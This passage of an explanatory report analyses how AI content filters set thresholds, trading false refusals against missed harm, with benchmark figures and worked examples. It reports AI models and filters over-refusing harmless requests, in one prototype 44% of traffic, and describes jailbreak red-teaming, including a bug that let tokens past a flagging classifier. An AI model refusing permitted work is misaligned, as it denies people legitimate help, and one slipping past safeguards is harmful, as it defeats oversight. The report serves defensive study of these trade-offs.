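Evaluators of agents often count refusals per attempt at a task, but their rules for doing so differ. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) uses two security benchmarks. For one, it counts a text refusal only if it appears in the final message of a failed attempt. For the other, it counts a refusal anywhere in the attempt, even if the agent later scored points.

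Counting by account can also understate how many people are affected. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, a customer may temporarily lose access to certain models because of suspicious cybersecurity traffic. If the customer hasn't given each of its users an identifier, the whole organisation may lose access. The deployer might then record one suspended account when hundreds of people have lost the service.

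An average false refusal rate can hide a much higher rate on one topic. Suppose that toxicologists send 5,000 of the 10 million daily messages, and that 4,500 of the 5,000 false refusals at the 0.05% setting are of their messages. The filter then wrongly refuses 90% of what toxicologists send and about 1 in 20,000 of everyone else's messages, while the average stays at 0.05%. A random sample of 10,000 messages would contain only about five from toxicologists, so the deployer probably wouldn't notice their high refusal rate unless it sampled by topic.

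The measured refusal rate also depends on what counts as a refusal. Weidener and colleagues sorted thousands of answers to biology prompts by how fully the models had complied. Clear and indirect refusals made up 30.2% of the answers. Counting empty or irrelevant answers as refusals raised the figure to 31.5%, and also counting answers that left out important parts raised it to 47.3%.

### Test sets and real traffic

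Researchers usually test for false refusals with harmless prompts that look dangerous. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests, gives the example "how to kill a Python process", which means stopping a running program. XSTest, the first test set made for this purpose, has 250 handwritten safe prompts. OR-Bench, described in the previous section, is far larger.

XSTest also contains 200 unsafe prompts, which *Safety for Whom?* (2026) rightly excludes when it calculates over-refusal. If a model refused 25 of the 250 safe prompts, its false-refusal rate would be 10%, but dividing by all 450 prompts would give 5.6%.

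The other method is to run the filter on a sample of real traffic. This normally gives a much lower rate, because most real messages look nothing like a dangerous request. Suppose, in the invented example, that harmless but alarming questions score on average 2 standard deviations above the harmless average. At the threshold that refuses 0.38% of harmless messages overall, the filter would refuse about 25% of the alarming ones. Both rates are correct, but the overall rate doesn't show how often the filter refuses people whose ordinary questions sound dangerous.

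Published tests show gaps of this kind, although they use ordinary benchmark questions in place of real traffic. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two defences that refused less than 1% of standard science, maths and programming questions. On XSTest, the model refused 12.22% without any defence, and the two defences raised this by 8.34 and 16.11 percentage points.

How much the false refusal rate rises on difficult harmless prompts depends on the classifier. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports how much more often guard models blocked harmful prompts than harmless ones. For one text guard, the difference was 87 percentage points when the harmless prompts were ordinary and 22 when they were deliberately difficult, so its false refusal rate must have been 65 points higher on the difficult prompts. For a second guard, the same subtraction gives only 9 points.

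Refusal rates also depend on the test set. *FalseReject* (2025) ran eight models on five sets of harmless prompts, and the average refusal rate ranged from 6.2% on OR-Bench to 40.65% on its own set. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 17.6% of XSTest and 84.33% of the FalseReject set. The ranking of models can also change from one set to another. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compared older sets with newly generated prompts and found that OR-Bench gave a similar ranking (a rank correlation of 0.779), while XSTest results had a weak negative relationship with the new ones. Differences in topic may explain part of the disagreement. In the new prompts, models refused 16.3% of harmless questions about hate and discrimination but 3.3% of those about illegal activities.

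A deployer can't convert a test-set score into a production refusal rate without knowing how much of its traffic resembles the test. Test sets are still useful for comparing two versions of a filter, or for finding a field where false refusals are more common than the average suggests.

A sample of real traffic can contain too few false refusals to estimate their rate precisely. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, 10,000 harmless messages would contain about five, and chance could easily make that two or nine. The sample also leaves out questions that people have stopped asking. If toxicologists stop using the service, its measured false-refusal rate falls, even though the filter is no more accurate on toxicology questions.

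### Who gets refused more often

How often users are wrongly refused depends heavily on their profession, as the chemistry questions in *Constitutional Classifiers* showed. At the same level of jailbreak resistance, larger classifiers generally produced fewer false positives on these questions, which suggests that some of the false positives came from classifiers too weak to interpret the questions correctly.

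How often biologists are refused depends heavily on which model they choose. The 19 models that Weidener and colleagues tested refused from less than 1% to about 95% of the same protein-design prompts. Some of those prompts involved dangerous toxins or pathogens, so not every refusal was a mistake. The researchers, who work for the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, count all of their main prompts as legitimate research, which a safety team might dispute.

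Evidence on whether false refusals vary by language is mixed. *HealMed* (2026) tested models on medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused none in English, 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu, and the latter two languages accounted for most of its overall rate of 0.44%. Newer models refused almost nothing in any language. What users say about themselves can matter too. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested how models respond when a prompt assigns the model a social or demographic identity. In a task about judging offensiveness, a mid-sized Gemma 2 model wrongly refused 13.18% of such prompts, while one small Llama 3.2 model refused none.

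*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, August 2026) tests whether adding a guard model increases false refusals in Arabic. The researchers gave five models 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts, mostly in formal standard Arabic. They ran each model with and without Llama Guard 3, then repeated the tests after fine-tuning the models on a mixture of refusals and helpful answers. The table shows the share of harmless prompts refused.

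| Model | Original, no guard | Original, guard | Fine-tuned, no guard | Fine-tuned, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 19.4% | 19.4% | 16.5% | 16.9% |
| Fanar | 28.8% | 5.4% | 14.0% | 22.0% |
| Llama | 10.6% | 14.0% | 22.0% | 18.5% |
| Qwen 3B | 9.5% | 10.1% | 22.6% | 14.8% |
| Qwen 7B | 8.3% | 8.8% | 18.6% | 11.6% |

The guard had no consistent effect. It mostly changed little on the original models, although Fanar improved a lot. After fine-tuning, it made Fanar worse and three other models better, but those three also refused fewer harmful prompts. Qwen 3B's refusals of harmful prompts fell from 92.8% to 82.4%.

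A filter that only adds blocks can't lower a refusal rate, so the decreases must have another cause, and the difference between two columns isn't the guard's own false-positive rate. Llama Guard 3 doesn't officially support Arabic, so the results show the risk of using a guard in a language it wasn't built for, not how a good Arabic guard would perform. The true refusal rates may also be higher than those in the table. People who checked a subset found refusals in 23.3% of the answers to harmless prompts, compared with the automatic judge's 16.7%.

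Refusals also varied with how the Arabic was written. Many users type it in Latin letters (Arabizi). On a smaller set of prompts artificially converted to Arabizi, the original Llama model refused 49.6% of the harmless prompts and ALLaM refused 45.0%. Fanar refused only 3.3%, but it also refused fewer than half of the harmful ones. The Egyptian and Levantine dialects generally caused milder problems. The Arabizi figures are the least certain, because the automatic judge's labels matched human labels on only 77.5% of those answers.

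## Rules for choosing the threshold

A trade-off curve shows which pairs of error rates a classifier can reach, but the deployer still has to choose a pair. The table applies five rules to the invented classifier from the earlier sections, on a service that handles 10 million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful.

| Rule | Setting in this example | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
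| Least expected cost | A miss is as bad as 10,000 false refusals | 0.5% | 7.7% |
| Recall floor | Catch at least 99% of harm | 4.7% | 1% |
| False-refusal budget | Refuse at most 0.05% of harmless exchanges | 0.05% | 24% |
| Review capacity | Flag at most 2,400 exchanges a day | 0.02% | 31% |
| Default | Block when harm is more likely than not | 0.00005% | 81% |

A team could plausibly choose any of these settings, and the same classifier would miss between 1% and 81% of the harm.

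### Least expected cost

The first rule compares the average cost of refusing an exchange with the average cost of letting it through. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives its standard form. If p is the probability that an exchange is harmful, refusing it costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average, where C_FP is the cost of a false refusal. Letting it through costs p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a miss. Refusing is cheaper when:

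p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false refusal. If a miss is as bad as 10,000 false refusals, the filter should refuse anything with a probability of harm above 1 in 10,001, or about 0.01%. It would then refuse even an exchange that is 99.98% likely to be harmless. Similarly, Elkan points out that a bank can rationally decline a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

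To find this setting for the invented classifier, the deployer has to turn a probability into a score:

1. Before scoring, the odds that an exchange is harmful are 1 to 99,999.
2. A score of t multiplies those odds by e^(4t − 8), which is the height of the harmful bell curve at t divided by the height of the harmless one.
3. The filter should refuse once the odds reach 1 to 10,000, so the multiplier has to be 99,999 / 10,000, or about 10.
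4. Solving e^(4t − 8) = 10 gives t = 2 + ln(10)/4 = 2.576.
5. At that threshold the false-positive rate is 1 − Φ(2.576), or 0.5%, and the miss rate is Φ(2.576 − 4), or 7.7%.

If a miss is as bad as 1,000,000 false refusals, the multiplier in step 3 drops to 0.1 and the threshold drops to 1.424. The two error rates swap, becoming 7.7% for false positives and 0.5% for misses.

The next table checks this by adding up a day's costs, with one false refusal as the unit.

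| False-positive rate | False refusals | Misses | Cost if a miss is 10,000 | Cost if a miss is 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.7% | 772,000 | 0.5 | 777,000 | 1.3 million |
| 5% | 500,000 | 0.9 | 509,000 | 1.4 million |
| 0.5% | 50,000 | 7.7 | 127,000 | 7.8 million |
| 0.38% | 38,000 | 9.2 | 130,000 | 9.2 million |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 23.9 | 244,000 | 24 million |
| No filter | 0 | 100 | 1 million | 100 million |

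Small errors in the threshold hardly matter. At a cost of 10,000 per miss, a false-positive rate of 0.38% gives almost the same total cost as the best setting. Large errors in the cost ratio matter more, and a deployer who assumes 10,000 when the true figure is 1,000,000 incurs about six times the minimum total cost.

The deployer also has to measure every cost from the same baseline. Elkan criticises a well-known credit dataset in which the cost to a bank is 1 for turning away a good customer and 0 for turning away a bad one. The bank's cash position is the same after either rejection, so the two entries should be equal. A deployer would make a similar mistake by counting a request's revenue as a gain when the request is answered and as a loss when the filter refuses it.

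Researchers who apply the rule to AI systems usually pick ratios for illustration. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), which concerns malicious documents planted for an AI system to retrieve, tries ratios from 1 to 20 and treats the choice as a matter of governance. On the invented service, where harm is very rare, a ratio of 20 would let 55% of the harm through. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same reasoning to releasing a whole model. Suppose a regulator thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. The regulator would need at least 915 tests without a failure to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 100, and 92,097 to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000.

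### When a score is not a probability

The cost rule requires calibrated scores, meaning, for example, that about 20% of the texts with a score of 0.2 are harmful. Many classifiers don't produce calibrated scores.

One cause is a difference in base rate between the calibration data and the live service. Suppose a developer calibrates the invented classifier on data that is half harmful. On that data, a score of 0.99 means the odds of harm are 99 to 1. On the live service, where the odds before scoring are 1 to 99,999 instead of even, the same text has odds of about 1 to 1,000. A deployer who applied the 0.01% cutoff directly to these scores, instead of the correct cutoff of 0.91, would refuse 62% of harmless exchanges.

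Elkan gives a formula for this correction. It assumes that only the share of harmful texts has changed, and that the harmful texts still resemble those in the training data. People trying to get past a filter have an incentive to write harmful texts that differ from the training data, which would violate this assumption.

Overconfidence is another cause. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models as moderators on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, and all six were overconfident. A common fix is temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant fitted to labelled data. The constants ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, so a stated 99% would become 85% for one model and 62% for another. Scaling reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

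Hu notes that the repair left every decision unchanged. That is true at a cutoff of 0.5, because temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5. It does move scores across a cutoff of 0.01, so a deployer who uses the cost rule would see different decisions.

A classifier can be accurate but badly calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest guard models in its tests but gave less reliable confidence estimates.

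Calibration on one set of data may also fail on another. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, studied prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to an AI system inside text that the system reads. They compared two sizes of Llama Prompt Guard 2, a specialist classifier, with Jev, a model that TypeSafe AI trained to answer a developer's question with a calibrated probability.

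Lan and colleagues fitted the temperatures for Prompt Guard on 2,000 examples and tested everything on 47,611 others. The average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency was 0.54 for Jev and 0.57 for the larger Prompt Guard after temperature scaling. Before scaling, the larger Prompt Guard gave the attacks it missed an average probability of only 1.1%. Scaling raised this to 29%, but the model still caught none of them at a cutoff of 0.5. Because 88% of the test items were attacks, these gaps would be different on ordinary traffic.

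A deployer can choose a threshold without probabilities by calculating the total cost at many thresholds on labelled data, as in the table above, and picking the threshold with the lowest total. Elkan recommends something similar for classifiers that rank cases well but produce extreme probabilities. The method still requires an estimate of the base rate and a sample of harmful texts that resembles the real ones.

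### Putting a price on a miss

Few companies would want to publish the number of false refusals that they consider as bad as one successful request for a weapon recipe. Their settings imply a number anyway, because the cost rule also works in reverse. For a false-refusal budget of 0.05%:

1. The threshold is 3.291.
2. The multiplier at that threshold is e^(4 × 3.291 − 8), or about 175.
3. The odds of harm for a text exactly at the threshold are 175 to 99,999, or about 1 to 570.
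4. The setting is therefore the cheapest one only if a miss is as bad as about 570 false refusals.

The same steps make a miss equivalent to about 6,900 false refusals for a budget of 0.38% and 410,000 for a budget of 5%. A value of 570 false refusals is far too low if a miss gives somebody usable instructions for mass poisoning, and far too high if it produces a rude joke. The implied value also depends on the base rate. In the cleaning-products shop, where 1% of questions are harmful, a budget of 0.05% implies that a miss is only 0.57 times as bad as a false refusal.

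The implied ratio isn't evidence of what the company believes, because someone may have picked the budget without thinking about harm. A miss by this filter may also cause no harm if another safeguard catches it, which would justify giving misses less weight. But the calculation restates an abstract percentage as a trade-off that a manager or regulator can accept or reject.

A serious objection to the cost rule is that nobody can accurately estimate the damage a catastrophe would do. Estimates for a successful biological attack could differ by a factor of a thousand, as could estimates of the chance that one answer would lead to an attack. In the invented example, each tenfold change in the ratio moves the threshold by 0.58 standard deviations, so a thousandfold uncertainty would cover most of the settings in the tables above. The base rate is also uncertain, and it affects the threshold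 in the same way as the cost. If harm is ten times rarer than the deployer thinks but each case is ten times worse, the best threshold hardly changes.

Another objection is that the company choosing the threshold may not bear all the harm from its errors. In Elkan's card example, the bank loses money from fraud and also loses the goodwill of customers it wrongly declines, so it has reason to balance the two. With an AI filter, a false refusal affects a paying customer, while a miss may harm a stranger. Suppose the company would bear only a tenth of the harm from a miss, through lawsuits and bad publicity. If a miss does 10,000 times as much harm as a false refusal, the company would count it as only 1,000 times as much. The setting that minimizes the company's own losses would then have a false-positive rate of 0.08% and a miss rate of 20% instead of 7.7%. The company could follow the rule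 perfectly and still let through more than twice as much harm as it would if it counted the harm to everyone.

Supporters of the rule can answer the second objection by having somebody outside the company set the ratio, but that doesn't make the ratio easier to estimate. For catastrophic harms, it helps more to vary the ratio with the severity of the harm. Elkan's card example already does this, because approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of the payment. With his figures, the bank should decline a $100 payment when the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $5,000 payment when it is above about 2%.

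A deployer can set a low threshold for weapons and a higher one for insults, provided the classifier gives separate scores. Each threshold then implies how many false refusals the deployer will accept to stop one more harmful request in that category. But false refusals add up across categories, so with ten categories, a false-positive rate of 0.05% in each could lead to the refusal of up to 0.5% of harmless requests.

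### A floor on recall

For the worst harms, a deployer can decide how much the filter must catch and accept whatever false refusals follow. The rule is to choose the highest threshold at which:

recall ≥ the floor

Medical screening often sets a minimum detection rate, because missing a cancer is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary test. In the invented example, false refusals increase quickly as the minimum detection rate rises.

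| Recall floor | Threshold | False-positive rate | False refusals a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.718 | 0.33% | 33,000 |
| 95% | 2.355 | 0.93% | 93,000 |
| 99% | 1.674 | 4.7% | 470,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.910 | 18% | 1.8 million |

Any floor implies a judgment about how many false refusals are as bad as one miss. For the 99% floor, that number is about 370,000. A floor is still useful in practice because a safety team may find it easier to agree on a minimum of 99% than on a number like 370,000.

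Requiring a high minimum detection rate from a weak classifier can make the service almost unusable. Lan and colleagues calculated that, whichever classifier they used, their systems would have to send more than 91.8% of inputs to a second, stronger reviewer to miss no more than 1% of attacks. The combined systems also blocked between 41% and 46% of harmless inputs. The reviewer was another language model, GPT-5.5, set to miss no attacks in its tuning data, where it flagged 98.6% of the harmless examples.

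Those systems do even worse on average penalty. Lan and colleagues set the penalty at 1 for a false refusal, 100 for a miss and 0.5 for a review, and the systems averaged 1.35 to 1.39 per input. Refusing every input without review would have averaged only 0.12 on the same data, because so few of the test inputs were harmless. On a service where nearly all traffic is harmless, refusing everything would average about 1 per exchange, so a deployer can't apply these figures to production.

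A team also needs enough harmful examples to check a recall floor. To be 95% confident that the classifier catches at least 99% of harmful content, the team has to test it on at least 299 harmful examples it has never seen, and it has to catch all of them. For 99.9%, the minimum is 2,995. Real examples of the worst harms are rare, so teams will probably have to write most of the examples themselves, and the floor then applies only to attacks like the ones they thought of.

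### A budget for false refusals

The Neyman-Pearson rule, named after two statisticians, caps one error and makes the other as small as possible. For a content filter the cap is usually on false refusals:

minimise the miss rate, subject to false-positive rate ≤ α

Here α is the false-refusal budget. With a single classifier, the solution is the lowest threshold that keeps false refusals within the budget. The rule suits companies because they can more easily estimate how many false refusals their users will tolerate than how much harm a miss would do. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) states that guards in production run at a small false-positive rate to avoid over-blocking.

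The false-positive budget doesn't depend on how much harm gets through. If a new kind of attack doubles the miss rate, the filter still meets its budget, and the rule gives the deployer no reason to change it. A filter can meet its budget and still miss most attacks. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the systems Lan and colleagues tested caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* describes a guard that reasons before it answers, with 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1. A 1% budget left that guard with only about a tenth of its recall.

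A threshold can also meet the false-positive budget on a sample but exceed it on live traffic. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) demonstrated this in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They drew 1,000 random datasets of 1,000 items each from two bell curves centered 2 standard deviations apart. For each dataset, they chose the lowest threshold that kept the sample's false-positive rate at or below 5%. About half of these thresholds had an actual false-positive rate above 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several parts of the data, did no better.

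The reason is simple. A threshold that exactly uses up the budget on one sample is about as likely to be slightly too low as slightly too high. Tong and colleagues' solution is to leave a margin. The deployer scores n harmless texts that played no part in training, sorts the scores and picks the k-th lowest as the threshold. The chance that the true false-positive rate exceeds α is at most the chance that n − k or fewer of the n texts would be false positives if the true rate were exactly α. The deployer chooses the smallest k for which that chance is below some tolerance δ, such as 5%. This is possible only if:

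n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For a budget of 5% and a tolerance of 5%, 59 harmless texts are enough. At the same tolerance, a budget of 0.05% requires at least 5,990, and with only that many, the deployer has to set the threshold at the highest score among them. In the invented example, the filter would then typically miss more than a third of harmful exchanges, compared with 24% if the deployer knew the curves exactly. More harmless texts reduce misses without any change to the classifier. With 100,000, the deployer could leave 38 above the threshold, instead of the 50 that the budget alone would suggest, and the filter would typically miss about 26% of harmful exchanges.

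The cost rule has no such guarantee. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of methods for data in which one class is rare, notes that the rule requires known costs and doesn't explicitly control either type of error. The mathematics behind the guarantee can also be used to guarantee a minimum recall, with harmful texts in place of harmless ones. The figures of 299 and 2,995 above come from that calculation.

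### Limits on both errors, and review capacity

A deployer may want a false-positive rate below 0.05% and a miss rate below 1%, but no single threshold on the invented classifier gives both. In *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, Rava and Gang (2026) use two thresholds and leave the cases between them undecided, as in a filter with a review zone. Their method sets a separate limit on each error and is designed to leave as few cases undecided as possible. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the standard Neyman-Pearson method kept one error near its 25% limit but left the other well above 25%. When undecided cases were allowed, both typical error rates were below 25%.

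The guarantee covers only the cases the classifier decides. If the invented filter refused everything above 3.291 and passed everything below 1.674, about 466,000 harmless exchanges a day would fall in between. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take about 15,500 hours of work a day. The final error rates would also depend on the reviewers' mistakes.

For many services, the number of reviewers therefore decides the threshold. The formula is:

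number of exchanges flagged ≤ reviewers × exchanges each can check

Ten people who work eight hours and spend two minutes on each exchange can check 2,400 a day. The invented filter would need a threshold of 3.5, where it misses 31% of harm. Ten more people would reduce the miss rate to about 24%. If traffic doubled while the team stayed at ten, it would rise to about 38%. The rule is useful for planning a team's work, but it makes the level of protection depend on the staffing budget.

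Human review helps most when the classifier has low confidence in the decisions it gets wrong. Hu simulated sending the least confident half of each model's decisions to human reviewers. The error rate on the remaining half fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B. For OLMo-2-7B it was still 24.7%, because that model made many of its mistakes with high confidence.

*SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents. Its guard can allow an agent's action, ask a person first, or refuse. One threshold separates allowing from asking, and the paper offers three settings for it: autonomous, balanced and conservative. A user who wants fewer questions can move this threshold without changing how many dangerous actions the guard refuses outright.

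Another design sets separate error limits for refusing and allowing. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns the mistakes users report into general rules, each of which recommends refusing or allowing. The system counts the later cases that support or contradict each rule, and uses a rule only if the evidence that it is reliable is strong enough. A deployer can require more evidence for rules that allow requests than for rules that refuse them, or the reverse. At the default requirement of 0.55, a rule needs about five supporting cases and no contradictions. Raising the requirement to 0.9 for rules that allow requests would increase the number of supporting cases needed to 28.

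These budgets limit the expected error of individual rules, not the false-positive rate or miss rate of the whole filter. Kim and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that the two settings give calibrated control over the trade-off. In their simulations, most surviving rules soon had so much support that changing the thresholds made little difference.

A deployer can also limit risk separately for each prompt. *Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2026) scores several possible answers for helpfulness and risk, then chooses the most helpful answer, or random mixture of answers, whose risk stays within a set margin of a safe refusal's. If nothing qualifies, the user gets the refusal. The paper reports that, with the same risk scores from Llama Guard 3, this method recovered 81 more responses that people judged safe than the best single cutoff did. This suggests that changing how the scores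 are used can sometimes help more than searching for a better threshold.

### The vendor's default

A deployer who does nothing gets the threshold that the vendor chose. It costs no effort and needs no labelled data, so it is probably the most tempting rule for small teams. A common default is:

block if score ≥ 0.5

Under the cost rule, 0.5 is the right cutoff for calibrated scores only if a miss and a false refusal are equally bad. On the invented service, that cutoff would wrongly refuse about five exchanges a day and miss 81% of harm. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, from the documentation for the programming library scikit-learn, warns that the library's default of 0.5 is "most likely not optimal".

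Lan and colleagues tested a default threshold of 0.5 on their prompt-injection data. Jev missed 65% of attacks. Both versions of Prompt Guard missed more than 90% and still flagged 10% and 14% of the harmless inputs. Even a vendor that tunes its defaults more carefully, as Mistral does, doesn't know how much a miss would harm the customer, and it may change the defaults later.

### A test of threshold tuning on a small sample

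*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) compares several ways to set a filter's thresholds at the same rate of false refusals. The authors put Jev in front of a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and used 720 prompts that two benchmarks label harmful and the 250 prompts from XSTest that sound alarming but are safe.

Their simplest filter blocks any prompt that scores at or above a single threshold. Their tiered filter has three thresholds. It passes prompts that score below 0.30 and blocks those that score 0.90 or above. For prompts in between, the model writes an answer, Jev scores it, and the filter blocks the answer if it scores 0.50 or above. The table shows these settings and the ones the researchers found by retuning.

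| Filter | Thresholds | Harmful prompts answered | Safe prompts refused | Answers reviewed, share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 73.2% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Single | 0.50 | 2.4% | 10.8% | 0% |
| Tiered, original | 0.30 / 0.90 / 0.50 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 8.1% |
| Single, 4% budget | 0.765 | 4.6% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Tiered, 4% budget | 0.60 / 0.80 / 0.45 | 3.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Single, 10% budget | 0.51 | 2.4% | 10.0% | 0% |
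| Tiered, 10% budget | 0.45 / 0.55 / 0.15 | 2.1% | 10.0% | 0.7% |

Raising the single filter's threshold from 0.50 to 0.765 cuts false refusals from 10.8% to 4.0%. The original tiered filter has the same false refusal rate, but it needs extra review and answers more harmful prompts, so it is worse than the single filter at 0.765. Someone who compared it only with the single filter at 0.50 would miss this and might credit the extra review for the lower rate.

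Retuning also helped the tiered filter. The researchers searched all three thresholds in steps of 0.01 for the best balance of the two errors, measured by an average of F1 scores. One of the best combinations, with thresholds of 0.60, 0.78 and 0.43, reduced the harmful prompts answered from 40 to 27 of 720. It still refused 10 of the 250 safe prompts, and answers needing review fell from 79 to 28.

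These gains are less certain than they look, because the researchers chose the thresholds and measured the results on the same prompts. In another test, they tuned both filters on 60% of the prompts, allowing at most 10% of the safe ones to be refused, and tested them on the other 40%. Both filters refused 14% of the new safe prompts and answered 2.8% of the harmful ones. After tuning, the tiered filter no longer reviewed any answers, so its apparent advantage disappeared.

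The overrun isn't surprising with so little data. The test portion contained 100 safe prompts, so the difference between 10% and 14% is four prompts. If the true rate were 10%, chance would produce 14 or more refusals about one time in eight. The 4.0% in the table is also uncertain, because 10 refusals out of 250 is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 7%.

The harm figures include some safe replies, because a request counts as "answered" whenever a reply reaches the user and a keyword search doesn't recognise it as a refusal. One of the researchers read 40 such replies from the unfiltered model and found 34 harmful and 6 safe. Of the 13 answers that the original tiered filter blocked at the review stage, 6 were safe.

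Tong and colleagues' method would have been stricter. To be 95% sure of staying within a 10% budget, a deployer with 150 safe tuning prompts would choose a threshold that refuses 8 of them, not 15. For the 0.05% budget in the running example, the method needs at least 5,990 safe prompts, so even all 250 would be far too few.

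## How a limit on false refusals limits protection, and what raises it

Capping false refusals also limits how much harm a filter can catch. If users of the invented service will accept a false-positive rate of at most 0.05%, the deployer can't set the threshold below 3.291, and at that threshold the filter misses 24% of harmful exchanges. To catch more, the deployer has to allow more false refusals or change something other than the threshold.

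### How the limit follows from the trade-off curve

The argument is short:

1. On stated data, a classifier has one false-positive rate and one recall at each threshold.
2. Lowering the threshold never reduces either of them.
3. A false-refusal budget α rules out every threshold at which the false-positive rate exceeds α. The lowest threshold that remains gives the highest recall available.

For two bell curves whose averages lie d standard deviations apart, the limit is:

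highest recall = Φ(d − t), with t chosen so that 1 − Φ(t) = α

A false-refusal limit of 0.05% gives t = 3.291. With a separation of 4, the highest possible recall is Φ(0.709), or about 76%. To reach 99% recall within the same limit, the average harmful score has to be 2.326 standard deviations above the threshold, so the separation has to be 3.291 + 2.326, or about 5.6.

| Separation | Highest recall, 0.05% budget | Highest recall, 0.38% budget |
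|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39% | 63% |
| 4 | 76% | 91% |
| 5 | 96% | 99.0% |
| 5.6 | 99% | 99.8% |

AUC would barely register the improvement from 4 to 5.6, rising from 0.998 to 0.99996.

The limit is specific to one classifier and one kind of harmful text. If attackers learn to write requests that score lower, the limit drops while the false-positive rate stays the same. The limit also describes only the filter, and the main model may refuse some of the requests that the filter misses. Karne's measurements give reason not to rely much on those refusals, because the score in that study did badly on exactly the harmful requests that the model was willing to answer.

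### The budget is a choice

The mathematics doesn't determine the limit on false refusals. Raising it from 0.05% to 0.38% would increase the invented filter's recall from 76% to 91% with the same classifier. The published studies of refusals don't establish whether users would accept the higher rate.

Anthropic's judgement of what rate of false refusals is acceptable has become stricter. In January 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers* described a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on real traffic as acceptable for one version of its filter, and presented a 0.38 percentage point increase in refusals for another version as compatible with deployment. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on the successor system, listed the same 0.38-point increase among the problems that had "limited the deployment viability" of the earlier one. Users' tolerance for refusals probably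 hadn't fallen much in a year, but Anthropic now had a filter that refused less, which made the earlier figure look worse.

A company can also accept more false refusals when the stakes rise. OpenAI rates its model GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, which means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. *Path to Astra* (2026) says OpenAI expects the safeguards at launch to create "more friction than we ultimately intend" and warns that they may stop legitimate work, including some that has no obvious connection with security. OpenAI doesn't give a false-positive rate there, so outsiders can't tell how much it raised its limit on false refusals.

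### The prototype that refused 44% of traffic

Anthropic's work on its Constitutional Classifiers is the best-documented attempt to raise the limit on protection. The first prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. Its developers had prioritized resistance to jailbreaks in both its design and its thresholds.

The "constitution" is a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. For example, it permits explaining school chemistry but forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model writes requests and answers that fit each rule, and software then translates, paraphrases and disguises them to imitate known jailbreaks. Anthropic trained two classifiers on the results. The input classifier reads the request, and the output classifier scores the answer again after every token (a word or part of a word). The system cuts the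 answer off as soon as a score passes the threshold.

Anthropic then invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak of the prototype, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, 183 active participants failed to find one that worked on all ten test questions. No threshold would have prevented one apparent success, because it exploited a bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

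A filter that refuses 44% of all traffic isn't a usable product, so this test is weak evidence of how well a usable one would hold. The improved version that Anthropic built for the same range of weapons is more informative. It refused about 1.74% of traffic and let through fewer of the participants' recorded attacks. Since both errors fell, the new version must have a better trade-off curve, not just a different point on the old one. The comparison somewhat favors the new version, because the participants had designed their attacks against the prototype.

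### The 2025 system

The best-known results come from a third version, which covers only chemical weapons. Anthropic chose its thresholds with a form of the Neyman-Pearson rule. The researchers tried combinations of input and output thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits:

- at most 0.5 percentage points more false positives than the unguarded model on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats
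- a false-positive rate of at most 5% on single questions from WildChat
- at most 5 percentage points more false positives on OR-Bench, the set of harmless prompts that look suspicious

The paper gives these limits but not the thresholds themselves.

In a large set of machine-generated jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the filter and 4.4% succeeded with it, so the filter missed about one in twenty of the attempts that Claude would have answered. Running Claude with the filter took about 23.7% more computing power than running Claude alone. Refusals on a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, a net increase of 19 conversations. According to Anthropic's announcement of *Constitutional Classifiers*, the increase was not statistically significant.

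Conversations about chemistry were refused or blocked more often. In a sample of 1,000 chemistry-related conversations from WildChat, Claude refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%.

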